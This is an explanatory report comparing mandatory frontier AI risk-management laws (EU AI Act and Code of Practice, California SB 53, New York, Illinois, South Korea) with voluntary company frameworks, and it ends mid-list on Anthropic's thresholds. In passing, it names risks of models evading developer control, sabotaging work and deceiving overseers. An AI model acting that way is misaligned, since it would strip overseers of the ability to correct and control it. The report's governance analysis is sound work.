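# Mandatory risk management frameworks for frontier AI developers and how they compare with voluntary ones

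## What a safety framework is and how the law came to require one

A safety framework is a developer's written policy for identifying, assessing and reducing the severe risks that a highly capable AI model could cause. These risks typically include help with building a biological weapon, automated attacks on computer networks, and a model escaping its developer's control. Frameworks cover "frontier" models, the industry's term for the largest and most capable general-purpose systems of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies began writing these policies voluntarily in 2023. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois turned the practice into law, though their laws differ in approach and force.

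Most frameworks center on a conditional promise, often called an if-then commitment. If a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, known as a capability threshold, the company must have stated safeguards in place before going further. Going further can mean releasing the model, using it inside the company, or continuing to train it.

A company might decide in advance that a model becomes dangerous once it can give a person with basic training in biology real help in making a weapon. The company then tests each new model for that ability, during training and again before release. As long as the tests show that the model lacks the ability, the company carries on as before. Once a model has it, or the company can no longer rule it out, the matching safeguards have to be working: training that makes the model refuse such requests, software that monitors its use, and security strong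 enough to stop a thief from copying the model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). If the safeguards are not ready, the company holds the model back until they are.

Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can still agree on a condition. Someone who doubts that models will ever help a novice build a weapon loses little by promising safeguards for the day they do. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, argues in its account of the European rules that fixing criteria beforehand has another benefit, because the developer cannot then loosen its tolerance for risk as a launch approaches. But under a purely voluntary framework, the developer can rewrite those criteria whenever it likes. It also chooses the threshold, designs the test and interprets the result. CSET reported in mid-2025 that, according to recent assessments,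 companies almost never defined what level of risk was acceptable, which left each developer wide discretion at release.

### The voluntary policies and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks before any law required them to. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first such policy. It defined AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling pathogens, with stricter security and deployment rules at each higher level. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which graded models from low to critical in several categories of risk. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came out in May 2024 and tied its safeguards to "critical capability levels".

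A few days after Google DeepMind published its framework, Britain and South Korea held an AI summit in Seoul where, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mistral AI from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. Under the main terms, as summarized by the law firm Freshfields, each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, due in France in early 2025. The framework would name the thresholds at which risks would become "intolerable" unless mitigated, and the steps the company would take to avoid crossing them. If no mitigation could keep the risks below those thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

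That last promise was stronger than anything the American states have since enacted, but each company would decide for itself which risks were intolerable. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed at Seoul to work on shared thresholds, including for help with biological and chemical weapons, but the French summit of February 2025 ended without any shared thresholds.

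The signatories' record on publishing frameworks was also mixed. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined after the summit, and the total reached 20 by February 2025. In March 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published framework. IBM, Samsung, Mistral AI and Zhipu were among those without one, and they faced no penalty for missing the deadline. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, had welcomed the commitments at the time, especially the promise to halt models that pose extreme risks. But he told Computer Weekly, in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, that regulation would have to accompany them.

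### Europe: a duty in the Act, a framework in the Code

The European Union was by then close to having such regulation. On 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened, its member states gave their final approval to the AI Act. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable of these models could cause. It lays four duties on them:

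- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level;
- to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The word "framework" does not appear among them. The article also does not explain how much mitigation is enough, and CSET calls the Act "relatively vague" on the point. A separate document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, provides the detail. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, and the Commission released it on 10 July 2025 (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). Its transparency and copyright chapters concern all providers of general-purpose models, while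 its Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few whose models carry systemic risk.

A company that follows this chapter has to write a Safety and Security Framework, which is nearly the same as the voluntary kind. According to the EU AI Act website's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the developer defines measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its models have not yet reached. It describes the safeguards for each tier, estimates when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far, and names who is responsible for managing the risk. It may go ahead with development or release only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for what its tests could have missed. The developer still decides what "acceptable" means, but CSET judged the chapter far more rigorous than companies' practices at the time.

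Signing the Code is voluntary, but every provider of a model with systemic risk must comply with Article 55. Providers that don't sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. European law therefore requires developers to assess and mitigate risk, but it doesn't strictly require a framework like the one the Code describes, which is one recognised way to prove that they do so.

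Under Article 55(2) of the Act, providers that comply with European harmonised standards get a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators will take them to be complying with the Act. These are technical standards that European standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request. Providers "may rely on" codes of practice to demonstrate compliance, but only until a harmonised standard is published. Commentators often credit the Code with more legal weight than this. CSET, for example, writes that signing it brings a "presumption of conformity". The law firm Crowell writes in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* that keeping to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. On the wording of the Act, the Commission could accept that a signatory had followed every measure in the Code and still find that it fell short of Article 55.

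Signing does bring practical advantages. On 1 August 2025 the Commission gave its formal opinion that the Code meets the Act's requirements, as reported in CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission promises in its *General FAQ* to focus enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code. It expects other providers to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code, and warns that they may face more requests for information and access to their models. Signatories can withdraw at any time. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose AI models, must review the Code at least every two years, and if the text changes, companies choose again whether to sign.

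Most of the leading Western developers signed the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories as of September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. An early report by the trade site TechInformed gave more than 25. Many of the other signatories, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, are not known for training models near the frontier, so the total is a poor guide to how many developers the safety chapter governs in practice.

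Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means (Reuters, 2025, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*). Meta refused to sign any of the document. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that go far beyond the scope of the AI Act (quoted in Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). TechInformed found no company based in China among the signatories. Not signing does not exempt a company from Article 55 if it places a model with systemic risk on the European market.

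The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, and by November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further information about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### California: a veto and a second attempt

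California's legislature first tried to require more than a written framework. In 2024 it passed Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047, which would have required developers to adopt a safety protocol before they began training a model and to build in a way to shut it down. Before release, they would have had to assess the model's risks and apply reasonable safeguards, subject to outside audit. The bill would also have banned them from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee the work. This summary comes from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill that succeeded SB 1047. Under SB 1047, the state could have challenged a company's decision to release a model as well as its paperwork.

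Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their abilities were heading. He then convened a group of experts to produce that analysis, and they published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025.

The report had to address what policy researchers call the evidence dilemma. A legislature that acts on thin evidence may lock in rules that do not work, but if it waits for proof, the harm may come first. The experts proposed regulation that would produce evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) trace the approach in their title to this report. Under that approach, the state trusts companies, which hold most of the technical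 knowledge, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. It also gives public bodies the means to check what the companies claim. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the study, co-led the California report and has since joined Anthropic, and another co-author now works at the state's Office of Emergency Services. Ziosi and colleagues too regard SB 53 as a first step that California will have to strengthen.

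SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, put the idea into law. Wiener also wrote this bill, Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirement is that large frontier developers, which it defines by computing power and revenue, write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must cover, among other subjects, the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations it applies in response, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.

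Californian law therefore lists the elements of the if-then rule that a framework must address, but leaves the company to decide what the framework says about each. The Assembly committee described the July 2025 version of the bill as a "light-touch approach" that did "not prescribe any particular standards", and the enacted law is no more prescriptive on that point. A developer could set high thresholds and weak safeguards and still satisfy the duty to write a framework. However, a company that departs from its own published framework now breaks state law. How much this constrains the company depends on how precisely it has worded its commitments.

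The committee's July 2025 amendments to SB 53 would have restored SB 1047's requirement for yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the final law does not include it. SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models. The amendments asked them only to disclose whether they had kept that ability for models under their control.

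Other states built on the Californian text. New York's legislature had passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, reviving the audit requirement that California had dropped. It requires yearly independent audits from 2028. Connecticut chose narrower measures, namely internal channels for reporting risks and protection for whistleblowers, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

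Congress has passed nothing comparable. Tam describes several bipartisan bills that would require audits, incident reports, evaluations before release and ways to suspend dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November 2026. The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements, chiefly the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced on 3 December that the signatories, who include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

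In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral voluntarily promised shutdown mechanisms by signing President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety. SB 1047 would have made such mechanisms compulsory in California two years earlier. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA objected that the text lacks enforcement power.

The table gives the position in early December 2026. It includes South Korea, whose law also obliges developers to manage risk.

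| Instrument | Regulator | Date of effect | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (the Code of Practice is one way to show compliance) | European Commission, through its AI Office | 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | Evaluate models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| California, SB 53 | Attorney General; Office of Emergency Services for incident reports | 1 January 2026 | Publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it |
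| New York, RAISE Act | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework close to California's and comply with it |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Illinois state authorities | Signed July 2026; audits from 2028 | Maintain a framework and undergo yearly independent audits |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Ministry of Science and ICT | 22 January 2026 | Manage risks across the model's life and report the results to the ministry |

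### South Korea and China

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of the Act concerns industrial policy and "high-impact" uses of AI such as medicine and hiring. Article 32, the part that resembles a frontier law, covers AI systems trained with more computing power than a limit the government sets by decree, currently 10^26 arithmetic operations. Their operators must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, and must run a risk management system that monitors safety incidents and responds to them. They must also submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Article 32 does not require them to publish a framework, so outsiders have less to examine than in California. The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

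China's main binding rules on AI chiefly control what a service may tell the public. Since August 2023, its measures on generative AI have required providers of services offered to the public that could sway opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. The measures do not require developers to set capability thresholds or tie safeguards to them. China's documents on catastrophic risks are voluntary. A national standards committee issued an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later, when it expanded its coverage of misuse for weapons and loss of control. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of safety commitments under an industry association. The closest Chinese counterpart to a Western company's framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published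 in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings.

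## Which developers, models and harms the laws cover

The EU and the three American states choose which models to regulate mainly by how much computation was used to train them, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, which Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, equates with the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The states set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and also use a developer's revenue to determine how heavy its duties are.

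### The tests for coverage

A model carries systemic risk under the AI Act if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as carrying systemic risk if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and an annex to the Act lists criteria for the decision, such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of users.

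Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument, and revenue is not a factor.

California's law applies to "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, if their training took more than 10^26 operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the statute's text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. A developer that first trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning therefore passes the threshold during the second stage.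 If it planned both stages from the outset, it was a frontier developer from the day training began, because the definition includes anyone who has started training and intends to use that much compute.

A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York copied these definitions in *S. 8828*, the State Senate bill that amended the RAISE Act. Illinois uses the same two figures, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

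The laws apply regardless of where a developer is headquartered. The AI Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market. The RAISE Act covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, with exceptions for academic research at the state's accredited universities and for a state research consortium. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the state laws reach effectively every major frontier developer in the world. The firm says only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

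These laws mostly do not cover companies that adapt someone else's model. In the EU, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if its changes use more than a third of the compute that trained the original, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. If the original carries systemic risk, a company that passes this threshold takes on all the systemic-risk duties. The American definitions depend on the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so a start-up that lightly fine-tunes a large open model would normally not be covered. A guide in the National Law Review still advises companies that fine-tune models to check closely whether they are covered.

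### Three invented developers

Suppose that three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, offer their models to customers in Europe, California and New York. Alder trained its model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, while Birch and Cedar each used 2 × 10^26. Birch had $300 million in revenue last year, and Cedar's corporate group had $2 billion.

| Developer | Brussels (AI Act) | Sacramento (SB 53) | Albany (RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027) |
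|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No duties | No duties |
| Birch | Same duties as Alder | Publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents, make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Same duties as in California |
| Cedar | Same duties as Alder | All of Birch's duties; also publish and follow a framework, summarize risk assessments in the transparency report, and send the state summaries on internal use | Same duties as in California; also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs |

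Alder would have no duties under the two state laws even if it earned $50 billion a year, because the revenue test applies only to developers that have passed the compute test. Under EU law, it has the same duties as Cedar unless the Commission accepts that its model is an exception.

Birch's model took as much compute as Cedar's and could be just as dangerous, yet neither state requires Birch to write down how it would manage the danger. Its transparency report must include details such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses, but need not assess catastrophic risk. New York's Attorney General can seek the RAISE Act's civil penalties only from large frontier developers, so Birch would not face them for breaching its duties there. The EU makes a much smaller allowance for size. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, small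 and mid-sized signatories of the Code may give less detail in the reports they submit on their models.

### Catastrophic risk in the American laws

SB 53 concerns only catastrophic risks, and its definition sets a high bar. The risk must be foreseeable and material. It must be a risk that a frontier model, through the way its developer builds, stores, uses or releases it, will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

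- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, and from the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. New York uses the same definition and exclusions, and Davis Wright Tremaine calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical".

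The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the three routes as separate harms, alongside the casualties and the damage, but the statute ties the routes to those outcomes. A model that helps someone make a nerve agent poses a catastrophic risk only if that help could contribute to casualties or damage on the required scale.

The wording leaves gaps even within the subjects the law covers. It counts expert help with a weapon but not with hacking. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the gang is arguably providing the human oversight that takes the attack outside the definition, and the model has not escaped anyone's control. The single-incident rule also excludes harm that accumulates across incidents, so ten thousand separate frauds costing $200,000 each would not meet the test, even though they would do $2 billion of damage.

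### Systemic risk, and the risks companies choose

According to the European Commission's guidelines (2025), systemic risks are specific to the most advanced general-purpose models and can have a significant impact on the Union market. Under Article 3(65) of the Act, that impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale to the products and services built on the model. This definition is far broader than California's list and sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of financial damage. But because the risk must be specific to the most advanced models, a danger that small, cheap models pose just as much, such as ordinary spam, is hard to call systemic.

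A definition this open gives a developer little guidance, so the Code names four risks that signatories must always assess. Campos, who founded the risk-management organisation SaferAI, lists them as:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, including help that makes large attacks easier for human hackers;
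- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, through targeting of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also search for other systemic risks through a structured process. An influence campaign that swung an election could be a systemic risk under the EU code, but it would count as catastrophic under California's law only if it also led to deaths or damage by one of the three routes.

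Before the Code, companies chose their own lists of risks. Campos complained in August 2025 that only some lists included persuasion, and only some included cyberattacks. He thought Google DeepMind might be the only company covering all the usual risks, but he wasn't sure. The following month, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework already covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and models that might undermine human control, so it now matches the Code's four risks fairly closely.

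The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but no longer tracks persuasion. It moves nuclear and radiological risks, along with abilities such as self-replication, to a second list that OpenAI studies without the same commitments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as rewritten in February 2026, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by a misaligned model and automated research, but none for cyberattacks or manipulation.

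All three companies single out the automation of AI research. SB 53 does not mention it, and the Code treats it as one possible source of loss of control. None of the companies treats harm to fundamental rights as a separate category. All three have signed the Code, so they have undertaken to assess manipulation in Europe even if their own policies omit it, though a framework written only for California could leave manipulation out.

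### Models that are never released

A developer can use a powerful model inside the company for months before releasing it, or never release it. The American laws' definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes risks from a developer's own use of a model. A large frontier developer's framework must explain how the developer manages those risks, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The framework must also cover the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but the statutes do not define "extensively." The developer sends the state periodic summaries of its assessments.

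The public learns much less about models that developers use only internally. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving an outside evaluator access does not count. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments to SB 53 replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models with confidential summaries. If Birch used its model only internally, it would not have to publish a transparency report under either state's law, but it would still have to report critical safety incidents.

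European law is less clear about models that are not on the market. The Act applies to providers that place a general-purpose model on the Union market, and its definition excludes models still in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97, an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts a company's own model from these duties if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the next sentence says that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations".

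Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, argues that the Act covers internal use. It concedes that the article on scope uses "putting into service" only for AI systems, not for models, which suggests that a model used in-house is not covered. But it argues that frontier companies build the models they use internally into systems with tools and permissions, and that under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider puts such a system into service.

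The argument is plausible, but it relies on a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but does not create duties. "Putting into service" also means use in the Union, so the term would be hard to apply to a model that runs only for staff in San Francisco. The Act separately exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. The position is clearer for a model being prepared for release, because signatories of the Code promise safeguards throughout its life, including development. For a model that will only ever be used inside the company, California's law is the safer basis for a duty.

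### The dispute over compute and revenue

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) presents training compute as a way for regulators to identify models of potential concern, not as a direct measure of danger. But developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model as capable as one trained today with 10^26 FLOP would need only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in two years. It would then fall outside all three state laws but remain above the European threshold. Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer when it answers, but that computation happens after training and so doesn't count toward the training total.

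Distillation creates another gap in coverage, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one and get much of the ability for a fraction of the compute. As first signed, New York's RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to an alert on JD Supra. The amended Act has no such provision, so it covers a distilled model only if the model passes the same 10^26 FLOP threshold as any other.

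Opinions also differ on which training compute to count. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends counting only the large initial training run, because the known relationship between compute and performance applies to that run and the developer doesn't have to keep recalculating the total. The states also count later stages of training, which takes more work but makes the rules harder to evade now that companies put heavy resources into reinforcement learning.

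The revenue test has different faults. It can place the full set of duties on a rich company whose models lag well behind the best, while giving lighter duties to a well-funded laboratory with little revenue. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the original RAISE Act instead applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute. Spending is a better guide to who is building large models, but New York dropped that test to match California. California's threshold rose from $100 million in revenue to $500 million during the bill's passage. California's legislature acknowledged the revenue test's weakness in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

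The main defence of tests based on revenue and compute is that a company can apply them before it starts training a model. It knows its revenue and can estimate its compute when it plans a training run. It can measure a model's abilities only once the model exists, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. SB 53 makes this reasoning explicit by requiring the officials who review its definitions to consider whether developers can know in advance that the law applies to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

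That is a good case for using compute as a first filter, but a weaker case for using it alone. The EU can designate a dangerous model below the threshold or exempt a harmless one above it. The American states have no equivalent power over individual models, so a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP stays outside their laws until someone changes the definition.

California can change its definition of a developer only by passing a new statute. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation, but the final law only requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027. New York's regulator will include any recommended updates in a yearly report from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, provides for similar reports from 2029.

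The European Commission can change its threshold by delegated act, a measure it adopts itself but that Parliament or the member states can block. In the EU, the pressure has been to raise the threshold, because 10^25 FLOP no longer marks the frontier. Campos reported that chairs of the Code's drafting groups had publicly suggested 10^26. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among that year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the existing threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it despite requests from experts and governments. The Act's consolidated text of 27 July still had the original figure.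 Raising the threshold to 10^26 would release Alder from its automatic duties under the Act, although the Commission could still designate its model.

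## Setting risk thresholds and testing models against them

Before a developer can apply an if-then rule, it has to decide how much risk is too much and estimate how much its own model poses. The EU's Code of Practice gives signatories a sequence of steps for doing both, while California's SB 53 leaves the method to the developer. Both let the developer decide what level of risk is acceptable, so in practice companies set their own thresholds.

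### The Code's process

Commitments 2 to 4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* describe the process. Signatories complete all of it at least once before placing a model on the EU market.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Examples of what would call for a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Research, incident records, information about this model and similar ones | A list with the Code's four named risks and any others the developer finds | A new use of the model |
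| Build scenarios | The list of risks | Accounts of how each harm could come about | A near miss that nobody had foreseen |
| Gather evidence | The scenarios, outside research, the model itself | Test results, including how well safeguards hold | New tools, further training, better test methods |
| Estimate the risk | The scenarios and the evidence | A probability and a severity for each risk | Signs that the earlier assessment was materially wrong |
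| Define tiers | The list of risks and what current models can do | Measurable levels, at least one of which the model has not reached | The yearly review of the framework, or an earlier one if it no longer fits |
| Judge acceptability | The estimates, the tiers and a safety margin | A decision on each risk and on the overall risk | Anything that undermines the reasons for the decision |

Suppose that Cedar, the invented developer with $2 billion in revenue, is about to release a model that is very good at writing software. Cedar must include cyber offence on its list of risks because the Code names it. It must also look for other candidates, and the chapter's examples range from major accidents and loss of privacy to concentration of power and non-human welfare. For each candidate, Cedar considers how quickly the harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, and what about the model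 could cause it, such as an ability to find software flaws, a tendency to deceive, or access to powerful tools. Cedar drops a candidate if it is not specific to the most advanced models.

Cedar then writes its scenarios. In one, a criminal gang uses the model to find a flaw in the control software of several water companies, builds an attack with its help and stops the pumps. The chapter doesn't specify how many scenarios Cedar needs or how detailed they must be. But the choice of attacker matters a lot, because Cedar's testers must get at least as much out of the model as that attacker could. To do this, which evaluators call elicitation, they give the model tools, more time to reason, better instructions and sometimes extra training, so that a low score reflects a lack of ability rather than weak testing.

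The evidence comes partly from outside the model, for example from incident databases, forecasts and interviews with experts. The rest comes from evaluations, which can include question sets, simulated attacks and "human uplift studies" that compare how well people do a task with and without the model. An appendix lists what makes an evaluation good enough:

- The result must be accurate in the test setting, which means adequate sample sizes and no test questions in the training data.
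- It must be a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
- Other researchers must be able to reproduce it.
- The testers need suitable access, including, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.
- They also need time, and the appendix gives 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

If Cedar's case for release depends on its safeguards, it has to test those too, with people actively trying to break them.

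Risk modelling connects these results to the scenario. Cedar traces the path from the gang's first contact with the model to the pumps stopping, and works out how the model changes the gang's chances along the way. It then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The European Commission text allows estimates in numbers, words or both, so Cedar could rate the harm "unlikely" with "high" impact. This lets developers estimate risks with little data, but it also lets two developers use the same word for very different odds.

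Cedar judges the estimate by the criteria in its framework. For each of the four named risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers of model capability. Cedar's lowest cyber tier might cover models that speed up a skilled hacker's work, and its highest might cover models that can break into a well-defended water company unaided. Cedar must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable and why using them that way keeps the risk acceptable.

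The safety margin in this decision has to allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that did not reveal the model's full abilities, and safeguards that someone later bypasses. It should also reflect how accurate similar assessments have been. The chapter requires only that the margin be "appropriate" for the risk and gives no figure. If Cedar finds a risk unacceptable, it must not proceed until it has reduced that risk.

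A signatory must repeat the full process whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for calling the risks acceptable no longer hold. If the cause is a deliberate change to a model already on the market, such as a new set of tools, it must finish the process before customers get the change. It must also repeat the process at least every six months for the most capable models. It can skip this six-monthly repeat if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, or if a more capable model will arrive within a month. It can also skip it for a "similarly safe or safer" model, one that scores no higher than an already assessed model on the relevant benchmarks and creates no new route to harm. Whenever it repeats the process, the signatory may reuse any earlier work that is still sound.

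Between full rounds of testing, signatories run lighter tests at points they have set in advance, such as after a given amount of training compute. If a result is worrying, they investigate further.

### What California requires instead

SB 53 devotes only a few lines to nearly all of this. It requires a large frontier developer to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including its thresholds, which "may include" several tiers (California, 2025). The statute doesn't require scenarios, a probability estimate, a tier the model hasn't reached or a safety margin, and it sets no standard for a good test.

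Cedar could describe its approach by writing that a committee of its scientists would review each model's results and judge whether they were alarming. It would then have to follow that approach and review the framework once a year. A Californian official could object if the committee never met, but would find it hard to object that Cedar's standards were too lax. The AI Office, by contrast, could ask whether a signatory's margin was appropriate and its tests were state of the art.

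California's restraint is defensible because a statute that named particular tests in 2025 would have been out of date by 2026. The Code avoids the same problem by requiring "state-of-the-art" methods without listing them, but this leads to arguments over what the phrase covers.

### How three companies define their thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, contains four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic's system cards call them CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1, the lower one, covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use such weapons. CB-2 covers models that could substitute for the few hundred specialists whose expertise a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon that could do at least as much harm as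 Covid-19. Another threshold covers models that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that later has catastrophic consequences.

The fourth threshold, for automated research, is the most exactly defined. Anthropic considers it met in either of two cases. In one, its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the other, the automation of AI research has led to a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions:

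1. Anthropic observes or expects twice the normal rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. The normal rate means both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
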